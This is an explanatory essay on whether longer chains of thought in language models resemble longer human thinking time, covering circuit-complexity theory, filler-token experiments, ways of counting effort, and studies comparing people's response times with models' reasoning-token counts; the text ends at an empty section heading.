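# Is More Chain-of-Thought Like More Human Thinking Time? The Analogy, the Evidence and the Tests

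## What it means to say that more tokens are like more time

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece, called a token, at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English hold about 75 words. Many current models write a long stretch of text before they answer, and their makers often describe this as letting the model think for longer. Researchers rely on this comparison when they decide how to test models, and some forecasters use it to convert token counts into hours of human work.

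A multiplication shows what the extra text can do. The machine-learning researcher Lilian Weng (2025), in *Why We Think*, uses 12345 × 56789 as an example of a question that people cannot answer at once. Someone with a pencil would break it up:

| Step | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12345 × 50000 | 617,250,000 | 617,250,000 |
| 12345 × 6000 | 74,070,000 | 691,320,000 |
| 12345 × 700 | 8,641,500 | 699,961,500 |
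| 12345 × 80 | 987,600 | 700,949,100 |
| 12345 × 9 | 111,105 | 701,060,205 |

After three steps the total still begins with a 6, and it passes 700 million only at the fourth. A model that answers directly has to produce the leading 7 before it has written down any of the products that determine whether that digit is a 6 or a 7, while a model that writes out the five lines can read them back as it writes the answer.

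Text of this kind, between the question and the answer, is a chain of thought. As Weng notes, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. Not counting the computation used to read the question, writing 100 tokens of working and then a five-token answer takes about 21 times as much computation as writing the answer alone. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training.

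### Where the comparison with thinking comes from

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a simple method for getting a model to write out its reasoning. The user puts a few problems with step-by-step solutions into the prompt, and a large enough model then writes out steps for the next problem too. The paper introduces the idea by asking readers to consider their own thought process when solving a multi-step word problem. It also gives a more mechanical reason for the method, which is that writing steps lets a model apply more computation to problems that need more steps.

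Reasoning models do this without examples in the prompt. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that ended correctly. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had trained the models to spend more time thinking before they respond, "much like a person would".

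The technical post of the same day, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), charts o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rises with what the post calls time spent thinking, but the chart's axis shows compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. OpenAI also reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, 83% when the answer was the most common one among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. (An earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.) The two higher figures for o1 come from parallel scaling, which spreads tokens over separate attempts. Only serial scaling, which spends them in one continuous attempt, looks much like a person thinking for longer. Taking the most common of 64 answers is more like having 64 people sit the same exam and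 vote.

Weng's essay ties the practice to psychology more explicitly. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes System 1 thinking, which is quick and automatic, from System 2 thinking, which is slow and takes effort. On this account, people make better decisions when they slow down enough to use System 2, and Weng presents the chain of thought as a way for models to do the same. Weng then offers an argument that doesn't depend on models resembling people. If a network has more computation available when it answers, and training rewards it for using that computation well, it will learn to use it.

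A single test score is hard to interpret if a model's results depend on how much it writes. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, and proposes plotting performance against compute instead. In *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides from the same year, Brown writes that o1 operated over seconds, its successor o3 over minutes, and a later system for olympiad mathematics over hours, and that software coordinating many model calls now runs for days or weeks. In an interview with The Transcript Desk, *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, he said the problem began when prompting for a chain of thought started to raise scores, and he praised the ARC benchmark for plotting its results against compute or cost. His slides also raise a safety concern, which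 is that evaluators typically spend less than $100 checking a model for dangerous abilities, while a state could spend $10 million.

Exams for people already work this way. A mark from a three-hour paper is informative because every candidate had the same three hours. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, adds that people and agents should both know their budget in advance, as exam candidates do, because anyone would plan a week's work differently from a day's. METR is unsure how large this effect is in practice.

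Brown still has doubts about the fast and slow analogy. Asked where it fails in the 2025 podcast interview Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that a model needs a certain level of System 1 ability before extra thinking helps. Brown thinks reasoning training on top of the 2019 model GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon would not improve at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. Brown then partly withdrew this objection, because the pigeon example suggests that animals and people need the same foundation. The other limit Brown raised is knowledge. Someone who does not know a stranger's date of birth and cannot look it up can reason towards a plausible decade but not to the date.

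*GIM* (2026), a study of how models perform across kinds of mental task, provides some of the evidence for this. It compared the same models at different effort settings on a common scale of ability. Going from medium to high effort added 0.26 points in logical reasoning and 0.22 in quantitative reasoning, but only 0.12 to 0.13 in world knowledge and in spatial tasks. (Spatial tasks had gained the most, 0.42, from the previous step.) People share both of the limits that Brown describes, so neither is much of an argument against the analogy. They do count against the stronger idea that enough thinking can replace ability or knowledge.

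### The case against calling it thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject the vocabulary altogether. They accept that intermediate tokens improve results but object to treating them as a record of thinking, which they say leads users to trust wrong answers and researchers to ask poor questions. A person says "aha" when something has just changed in their mind, but when a model writes it, the authors argue, the only difference at the next step is one more token in the text.

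Their main evidence comes from mazes. The group trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mazes together with the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve them. They trained other models on mazes paired with the steps for a different maze. These models found paths as well as the first models, or better. The group suggests that a chain of thought may be a learned addition to the prompt that raises the probability of a correct answer, whether or not a reader can follow it as reasoning.

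Kambhampati and colleagues are equally sceptical about length. On mazes like those in its training, a model wrote longer working when the search was harder, as if it were adjusting its effort to the difficulty. The researchers then tested a model trained on complex mazes in an open space with no walls, where A* needs hardly any steps. The model failed to find the path and often wrote extremely long working, in many cases until it had used up its context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought also grew longer during training, which its makers took as a sign that it was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the training method divides the reward for a correct answer equally among all the tokens, and that this by itself encourages longer text.

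The swapped mazes bear less on the comparison with time than they may seem to, because that comparison is about amounts. A text could be nonsense to a reader and still help a model the way an extra ten minutes helps a student. The open maze is a more direct problem, because there the amount itself is wrong. Still, the models in that experiment had learned a single kind of puzzle, and large reasoning models train on far more varied material, so the failure may not carry over to them.

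### Four claims in one comparison

People who say that more tokens are like more time may mean any of four things, and the evidence for them differs.

The ordering claim is that problems that take people longer also take models more tokens. It would be true if ranking problems by response time, the time a person takes to answer, gave much the same order as ranking them by the length of the chain of thought. An MIT study of response times made this comparison. The open maze counts against the claim, since a person would see the route at a glance.

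The returns claim is that extra tokens improve a model's results on the same problem in the way extra time improves a person's. It would hold if candidates' marks rose steadily over the hours of an exam and a model's accuracy rose along a similar curve as its token budget (the most tokens it may use) increased. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. This counts against the returns claim for those two models, unless people with too much time also begin to change correct answers to wrong ones.

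The conversion claim is that one stable conversion rate between tokens and hours of human work applies across tasks and models. If it were true and an hour's programming took about 60,000 tokens, an hour's bookkeeping would too, for both this year's models and last year's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has plotted the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task against human task time, the time a skilled person takes, and found a useful trend with wide variation around it.

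The most ambitious claim, the reach claim, is that with enough tokens a model can do whatever a person could do with enough time. It would gain support if models, given larger and larger budgets, solved every problem that people eventually solve. A proof that a graduate student finds in a month and a model does not find at any budget would refute it. No one can run an unlimited budget, so in practice a test can only show that a model failed within some number of tokens. Even so, METR sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that would have been almost impossible for an earlier model at any expenditure. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes a similar point about training, which can enable a model to do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference compute. If so, the reach claim was false of those earlier models on those tasks.

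Evidence for ordering, returns or conversion does not establish the other two. Ordering compares different problems, while returns compares different amounts of effort on one problem. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the same distinction, noting that an agent may use more tokens on a bigger task simply because it involves more work. A model could also write at length on hard problems because the solutions in its training data were long, and gain nothing from the extra text. A correct order also does not imply a stable rate. Suppose three problems take people 1, 10 and 100 minutes and take a model 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The order is the same for both, but the rate falls from 1,000 tokens per minute to 30.

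Suppose that doubling a model's tokens helps as much as doubling a person's time on every problem. The returns claim is then true. But a crossword clue that takes a person one minute might take the model 10,000 tokens, and a page of algebra that takes the person ten minutes might take the model 1,000. The number of tokens per minute of human time would differ by a factor of 100, and the problem that takes the person longer would take the model fewer tokens.

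If a conversion rate between tokens and minutes held exactly for every problem, the ordering claim would follow. But the rates people can use in practice are averages over groups of tasks, and an average can be stable even when the order is wrong. For example, four problems might take people 10, 20, 40 and 50 minutes and take a model 50,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 tokens, respectively. If one group contains the 10- and 50-minute problems and another contains the 20- and 40-minute problems, each group totals 60 minutes and 60,000 tokens. Both groups then have a rate of 1,000 tokens a minute, even though the problems that take people longer take the model fewer tokens.

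A stable rate does not settle the returns claim either, as METR's comparison of score curves shows. If H(t) is a person's score after t minutes and M(x) is a model's score after x tokens, the conversion rate at any target score is the x that reaches it divided by the t that reaches it. This ratio is the same at every target only if one curve is a stretched copy of the other, so that M(kt) = H(t) for a fixed k. Someone who measures at a single pass mark could find the same k on many tasks without learning how the curves compare above that mark. METR generally draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's, and thinks this is accurate for most tasks today. Above the pass mark, another hour may therefore still improve the person's work when another 60,000 tokens would do little for the model's.

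### What to count as effort

All four claims require a measure of the model's effort, and there are several candidates. Reasoning tokens, which are those in the chain of thought alone, come closest to what people mean by thinking time. A sample record in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens that the user pays for but never sees. Counting only reasoning tokens omits the work a model does in its visible answer or in the commands it sends to other programs. Token counts also depend on how a model divides text. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that its model Claude Opus 4.7 divides text in a new way, so the same input can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The amount of computation per token also varies,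 since a large model does more than a small one.

Total tokens include everything a model reads and writes on a task. For an agent, a model that works through a job in many steps, this count can be misleading, because the agent may reread the whole record of its work at every step. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens in each of 20 steps writes 20,000 tokens and rereads 190,000. A person who remembers the morning's work doesn't spend comparable time going back over it in the afternoon. Total tokens would therefore overstate the work of such an agent, though reasoning tokens alone would understate it.

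Wall-clock time, the time that passes on an ordinary clock, is a less natural match for human hours than it seems, because the work a system does in an hour depends heavily on hardware and on how much runs in parallel. When OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the system had the same ten hours for six problems as the human contestants, but the amount of work differed. The system generated many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit. According to Brown's slides, parallel methods give an answer sooner than one long chain of thought but use compute less efficiently. For agents, wall-clock time also includes time spent waiting for other programs to finish.

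Money puts people and models on the same axis, and METR considers it the more natural unit for direct comparison. It can also cover costs that tokens leave out, such as the price of running an experiment. But prices change for reasons unrelated to effort. OpenAI publishes separate prices for batch jobs and for input that its servers have already stored, and has sold one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at a promotional rate. Over longer periods, prices change much more. Epoch AI points out that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, and Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. A conversion rate in dollars would therefore soon be out of date.

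For any of these units, a model's limit is different from the amount it actually uses. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) allows 131,072 tokens for a mathematics or programming problem in its basic setting and 393,216 for an agent's task. When it raises the token limit, it also raises the limits on model calls, tool calls and wall-clock time in step. Since a model can stop well before its limit, the study reports the tokens and dollars each run used alongside its accuracy.

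## What an extra token adds to a model's computation

The number of tokens measures effort only if each token lets the model do something more. Following a transformer as it produces one token helps show what that is.

In a forward pass, the model turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and runs these vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position use earlier positions' vectors from the layer below, and a small network transforms the result. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text. The next forward pass starts at the bottom layer with a text that is one token longer.

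Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this loop as a formula. If f(x) is the token that the model produces after the text x, and a dot joins a token to the end of a text, then

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

The network f is the same at every step, and only the text changes.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and answers at once with a single token. Nothing in the question can then pass through more than 100 layers on its way to the answer. A longer question doesn't change this, because the model handles the extra positions side by side. If the model writes 1,000 tokens first, the result from the top of each pass enters the bottom of the next, and the longest sequence of steps that build on one another grows to about 100,000. The same number of dots, placed after the question by someone else, would cost as much computation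 without lengthening the sequence:

| Between question and answer | Computation after reading the question | Longest sequence of layer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 pass | 100 |
| 1,000 dots, fixed in advance | about 1,000 passes' worth | 100 |
| 1,000 tokens that the model chooses | about 1,000 passes | about 100,000 |

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Ceiling of a Task* as the difference between width and depth. Dots widen the computation, but only a token that the model produces and then reads back deepens it.

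The figure of 100,000 is a maximum. Only the chosen token gets from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so the whole chain of 1,000 tokens can carry at most about two kilobytes. A token the model was bound to write, such as the "fact" in "as a matter of fact", carries almost no information.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

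A person with five cups in a row and a written list of swaps can work out where each cup ends up by following the list one swap at a time. With enough helpers, the work goes faster. One person combines swaps 1 and 2 while another combines 3 and 4, and so on down the list, and then they combine the results in pairs until one is left. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds a round, but a transformer cannot add layers when its input gets longer.

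Theorists state the limit in terms of TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Most theorists believe the cups problem lies outside it.

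Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a chain of thought adds, depending on how its length grows with the length n of the input:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route connects two points on a map of one-way streets |
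| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, the three middle rows correspond to roughly 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. The proof shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, by writing t tokens. Each token records what the machine has just done, and the model reconstructs the machine's memory by looking back over these records. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the longest chains would probably be impractical for a large model.

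In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume, more realistically, that the model rounds every number to a fixed number of digits. Without a chain, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. With T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which a network can do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest case. The others were composing permutations (the cups), repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit. Without a chain, a network had to be very deep to learn these three tasks, or failed even then. With a chain, a network only slightly deeper than the minimum could learn them.

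These theorems depend on several assumptions. One is that the cups problem lies outside TC⁰, which nobody has proved. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still describes strong lower bounds against that class as a central open problem. Li and colleagues' fixed-precision setting needs no such conjecture, because the cups problem provably lies outside AC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. For the positive results, they also use an idealised form of attention that weights the selected positions equally, and they slightly change how the network masks and normalises its vectors. These positive results prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. All the results concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out a given model solving a given short problem at once.

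He and colleagues measured how many steps a real network can track, using a task like the cups in which the network follows a list of rotations of an object that can take 60 orientations. Without a chain, a two-layer network kept track for about 8 rotations, a four-layer network for about 30 and an eight-layer network for about 110. Doubling the depth nearly quadrupled the number of rotations, which is possible because a network can combine rotations in pairs, like the helpers with the cups. Networks that wrote down the orientation after each rotation were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. When they replaced the written orientations with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

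Networks trained to write down only every second orientation, or fewer, also did no better than guessing. He and colleagues take this to confirm that the chain must grow with the input, but limited depth is unlikely to fully explain the failure. A four-layer network that can follow 30 rotations without writing anything down should have enough layers to combine two rotations. Training may have failed to find the method.

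The group then gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, the same task in words. The prompt listed the result of every rotation from every orientation, so a patient person could have solved it by looking up one entry after another. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. On longer lists it never got above 7.5%. A model therefore needs room for enough sequential steps to solve such a problem, but having that room does not ensure that it will carry them out correctly.

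### Tokens as stored state

Depth is useful only if each pass can build on earlier results, which are kept in the written text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word before each loss. This person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, but most of the work done in each ten seconds would not be written down.

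In practice, models store the vectors from earlier positions in a key-value cache. Levy and colleagues point out that this only saves time, since the model would compute the same vectors again from the same text. The comparison with a person's notes is therefore imperfect, because notes supplement a person's memory, whereas the text is all that passes from one of the model's steps to the next. A person may also make progress on a problem without writing, but a standard language model does no computing when it produces no tokens.

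Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, to illustrate the difference between stored results and the work behind them. Each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that extends the list one number at a time needs all the earlier entries, but the list does not show how it multiplied and added them. Another program might write only every second number, work out the missing ones each time, and reach 42 with half as many entries. A third might add ten to everything it stores and write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well but mislead a reader. Two models could therefore perform much the same calculation and write very different numbers of tokens.

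Experiments on small models support the idea that tokens store values. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. When they removed everything except numbers and symbols from the worked solutions used for training, accuracy was about the same or better, so words such as "carry" had contributed little. They also changed individual numbers while the model was working. In a calculation of 8493 × 7, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model used the new value as a program would use a variable's, writing 59471 instead of the correct 59451.

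The model did not always use what it had written. When it multiplied by 1, it tended to copy the original number and ignore an altered digit. Zhu and colleagues also found a limit to how much computation one token could do. Storing a whole number in one special vector instead of several digits hardly affected multiplication. But accuracy on larger numbers fell almost to zero when they merged neighbouring results in the grid task, which made the model do up to three times as much calculation between stored values. The computation behind a token in this model therefore ranged from almost none up to that limit.

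He and colleagues ran related tests on larger models and real mathematics problems. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. Shuffling the chain's sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain. These results are weaker evidence about the intermediate steps than they might appear, because a finished chain usually contains the answer, and a model can pick it out of shuffled sentences without following the argument. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chain on the AIME, the model got 33% of problems right, and the answer had already appeared in that half on 38% of problems.

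### Dots in place of words

Extra tokens can help a model even when they are meaningless and store no results. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on lists in which each entry was a row of several digits. It had to say whether any three entries added up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. The transformer failed on long lists when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots came before the answer.

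The dots help because the problem splits into independent parts. Each dot's position can add one pair of entries in one layer, then check in the next layer for a third entry that completes the sum. The network processes all the pairs in parallel, so it needs many positions but very few layers. No number of dots can take a transformer outside TC⁰, so they would not help with a long enough list of cup swaps. Training a model to use the dots was also hard. It succeeded when the training data included worked solutions made of independent sums, and failed when later steps in those solutions depended on earlier ones. Filler had not helped commercial models of 2023, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

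More recent models do gain from filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between question and answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. On questions that required adding two numerical facts, it rose only from 21% to 24%. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained slightly on one task and not at all on addition. Very long filler brought no further benefit and eventually reduced accuracy. Filler placed before the question did not help.

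Brauer and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in the model's computation at the dots. They converted the vectors inside the network into the tokens they most resembled, and found the first fact at the early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. They then moved the stored vectors at the dots from one question to another. The answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, so the model was using the information stored at the dots. On the equations, the pattern looked like a single ordinary pass spread over more positions, unlike written reasoning, where each value appeared immediately before the model wrote it down.

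Some of the benefit of filler may not come from working on the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports gains of up to 13 percentage points in tests of 13 models, depending on the model, the task and the filler. For one model, every kind of filler helped with counting the variables in a piece of code, but none helped with multi-step arithmetic. On multiplication, the gain remained even when the researchers kept the filler positions from using anything before them, including the question. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention. Further training did not produce a benefit that lasted when they tested the model.

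The comparison with human time depends more on whether extra tokens add width or depth than on the size of these gains. An extra minute is like added depth, because it lets one person take further steps that each build on the last. Added width is closer to having more people look at the problem for the same short time. An extra token can add either, so you can't tell from a token count which one the model gained.

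### Steps that leave no tokens

A model's computation can also get deeper without any visible text. He and colleagues discuss models that feed their final vector back in place of a word, and others that run the same block of layers several times before writing anything. If a model went through its layers ten times for each token, 100 tokens would allow as many sequential steps as 1,000 tokens from an ordinary model of the same depth. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, training a model to reason in a short series of abstract tokens that belong to no human language. Comparing such models with ordinary ones by counting tokens would underestimate how much sequential work they do.

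Under the same assumptions about circuits, He and colleagues prove that no training method can compress the reasoning for a long serial problem into a fixed number of tokens or hidden steps. Developers can remove repetition and replace words with vectors, but some steps that depend on earlier steps have to remain.

### Which of the four claims theory reaches

These results support the reach claim most. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. The architecture therefore allows a model to carry out any procedure that a person could follow on paper, provided its chain of thought can be long enough. A model that answers at once can't carry out all of these procedures. But the theorem lets the parameters be chosen to suit the procedure, while an actual model has the parameters it got from training and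 a finite context window. The theorem therefore removes one objection to the reach claim but doesn't establish the claim for any model in use.

The theory gives narrower support to the returns claim. A serial problem has a minimum chain length, and the survey cites work that calculates this minimum for several natural algorithms. A model can't reliably solve the problem with a shorter chain, and the theory gives no reason to expect further gains from a longer one. This suggests a threshold for a single problem. If an exam's problems had many different thresholds, the model's score would still rise gradually with its token budget, as a person's score does with time, but the theory doesn't imply that the two curves have the same shape.

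How much a chain of thought helps also depends on the task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, an analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that prompting for one helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Extra sequential steps should help most with symbolic problems like these.

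In theory, the ordering claim should hold for some tasks but not others. Fifty swaps of the cups take a person longer than ten, and the model should also need more tokens for them once the list of swaps is too long for a single pass. The claim should fail on tasks where people spend their time on work that a transformer does in parallel. Pfau and colleagues note that a standard transformer can count, in one pass, the pairs of numbers in a list that sum to zero. A person checking every pair in a list of 50 numbers would have to do 1,225 sums.

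The theorems cannot establish the conversion claim, because they don't measure human time and they ignore constant factors. A chain of 2n tokens and one of 200n tokens both count as linear, though the second is a hundred times as long. The rotation experiments also give a reason to doubt that one conversion rate could hold across models. If a deeper network can follow many more rotations in a single pass, it could in principle record its progress less often and solve the same problem in fewer tokens, while a person would still need the same amount of time.

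## Whether problems that take people longer also take models more tokens

In theory, people and models should both take longer on a problem when its difficulty lies in a long series of dependent steps. Researchers have tested how often this happens by giving people and models the same problems. The best-known comparison, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, comes from the laboratory of the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Fedorenko and three colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025.

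The group timed volunteers to the millisecond on problems from seven tasks and counted the reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 generated on the same problems. They counted tokens instead of timing the model because a model's speed depends on its hardware, according to MIT News (*The cost of thinking*). The details below come from two papers that reused the study's data, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026).

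| Task | What a problem asks for | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric arithmetic | A calculation written in digits | 84 | 60 for both formats |
| Verbal arithmetic | A calculation written in words | 84 | 60 for both formats |
| Syllogisms | A judgement about a deductive argument | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Whether a set of statements is consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | A conclusion from linked comparisons (A is taller than B, B than C) | 84 | 310 |
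| Intuitive reasoning | A judgement about causes in a short everyday story | 144 | 58 |
| ARC puzzles | The rule that turns one coloured grid into another, applied to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

Within each task, de Varda and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of the response time, so that a doubling counts the same at any length. A correlation of 1 would mean all the problems lie on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean there is no linear trend. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the mean correlation over the seven tasks was 0.57.

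A correlation r can be converted into the chance that, of two randomly chosen problems, the one that takes people longer also takes the model more tokens. If the logarithms of human time and token count both follow a bell curve, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.57 it is about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within these tasks, the two orderings therefore tend to agree, but with many exceptions.

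### Why 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks

De Varda and colleagues also averaged the times and token counts for each task. Across the seven tasks, average time and average token count had a correlation of 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both.

Averaging alone can greatly raise a correlation. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) shows this with a different task, in which 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. For individual decisions, the correlation between response time and chain-of-thought length was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged about 27,000 decisions into 28 groups, based on the kinds of offensive language in the two posts, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and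 0.93. It rose because averaging removed the variation between individual decisions, such as one person's slow reading or another's haste.

With so few points, a single extreme task can also produce most of the correlation. Suppose six tasks take people either 10 or 20 seconds and take a model 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, with each combination occurring once. The correlation between log time and log tokens is zero. Adding a seventh task that takes people 320 seconds and the model 32,000 tokens raises it to 0.88.

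The ARC puzzles might have had this effect, but they are probably not the whole explanation. Hu and Wang left them out, used two other models, and still found a correlation of about 0.89 across the remaining six tasks. Even if those six were a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.99.

Whole tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with thinking. For example, a story takes longer to read than a sum. In the ARC puzzles, people build their answer by editing a grid, so part of the measured time is clicking. Wang reports a median of 16 edits in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest. Within the ARC task, where every problem has the same format, the order by human time and the order by model tokens are much less similar than they are across tasks. Wang found rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning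 models, which means the two orders agree on about 55% to 60% of pairs of puzzles.

### Three objections and the replies

PNAS published three critical letters about the study, and de Varda and colleagues answered each of them. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that a correlation does not show that the tokens help the model solve the problem. When they varied the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about problems as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that it may have learned how much to write for each type of problem instead of adjusting its effort as it works. As Davidson notes, it could have learned this by imitating longer solutions to harder problems in its training data.

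De Varda and colleagues replied that chain-of-thought length is related to accuracy and also varies with features known to make arithmetic hard for people. In their view, the 2 + 2 example reflects the minimum the model writes even for trivial problems. Davidson adds that imitation is only part of how such models learn, since reinforcement learning can also shape how much they write.

The accuracy result counts against the returns claim more than the ordering claim, and the tasks left little room for improvement. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 97% correct across the six tasks other than ARC, compared with 86% for people. But the objection does undermine one interpretation of the correlation, that a model writes more on a problem because solving it requires more tokens.

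Yueqing Hu, who later co-wrote the Hu and Wang paper, also objected that the written steps may help a model produce its later text without recording the computation that leads to the answer. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports a finding that fits this view. Models perform almost as well when researchers remove half of the steps. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a chain of thought can track how long people think even if the chain is not a faithful record. People's spoken accounts of how they solve problems are not fully faithful either.

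This reply is sound for the ordering claim. If half of every chain were padding, removing it would halve all the token counts and leave their order unchanged. Padding would weaken the correlation only if models added much more of it to some problems than to others. It is a bigger problem for the conversion claim, because the number of tokens per minute would depend partly on how wordy a model is.

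The third critic, Marin Dujmović, compared a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues accept this. They describe the similarity at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns what a problem demands of any solver rather than the steps a particular solver takes. MIT News reports that they never took the match to mean that models recreate human intelligence, and that they suspect the actual computation is not in language at all.

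Models could use more tokens on the problems that take people longer without sharing a mechanism with people, but there would then be less reason to expect the pattern to hold for new kinds of problem. Kambhampati and colleagues' open maze is one exception to the pattern. *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, an article in The Decoder, describes another. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more reasoning tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square the result. The comparison did not rely on timing people, but a person would presumably take longer on the problem with the extra step.

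### What changing the effort setting can test

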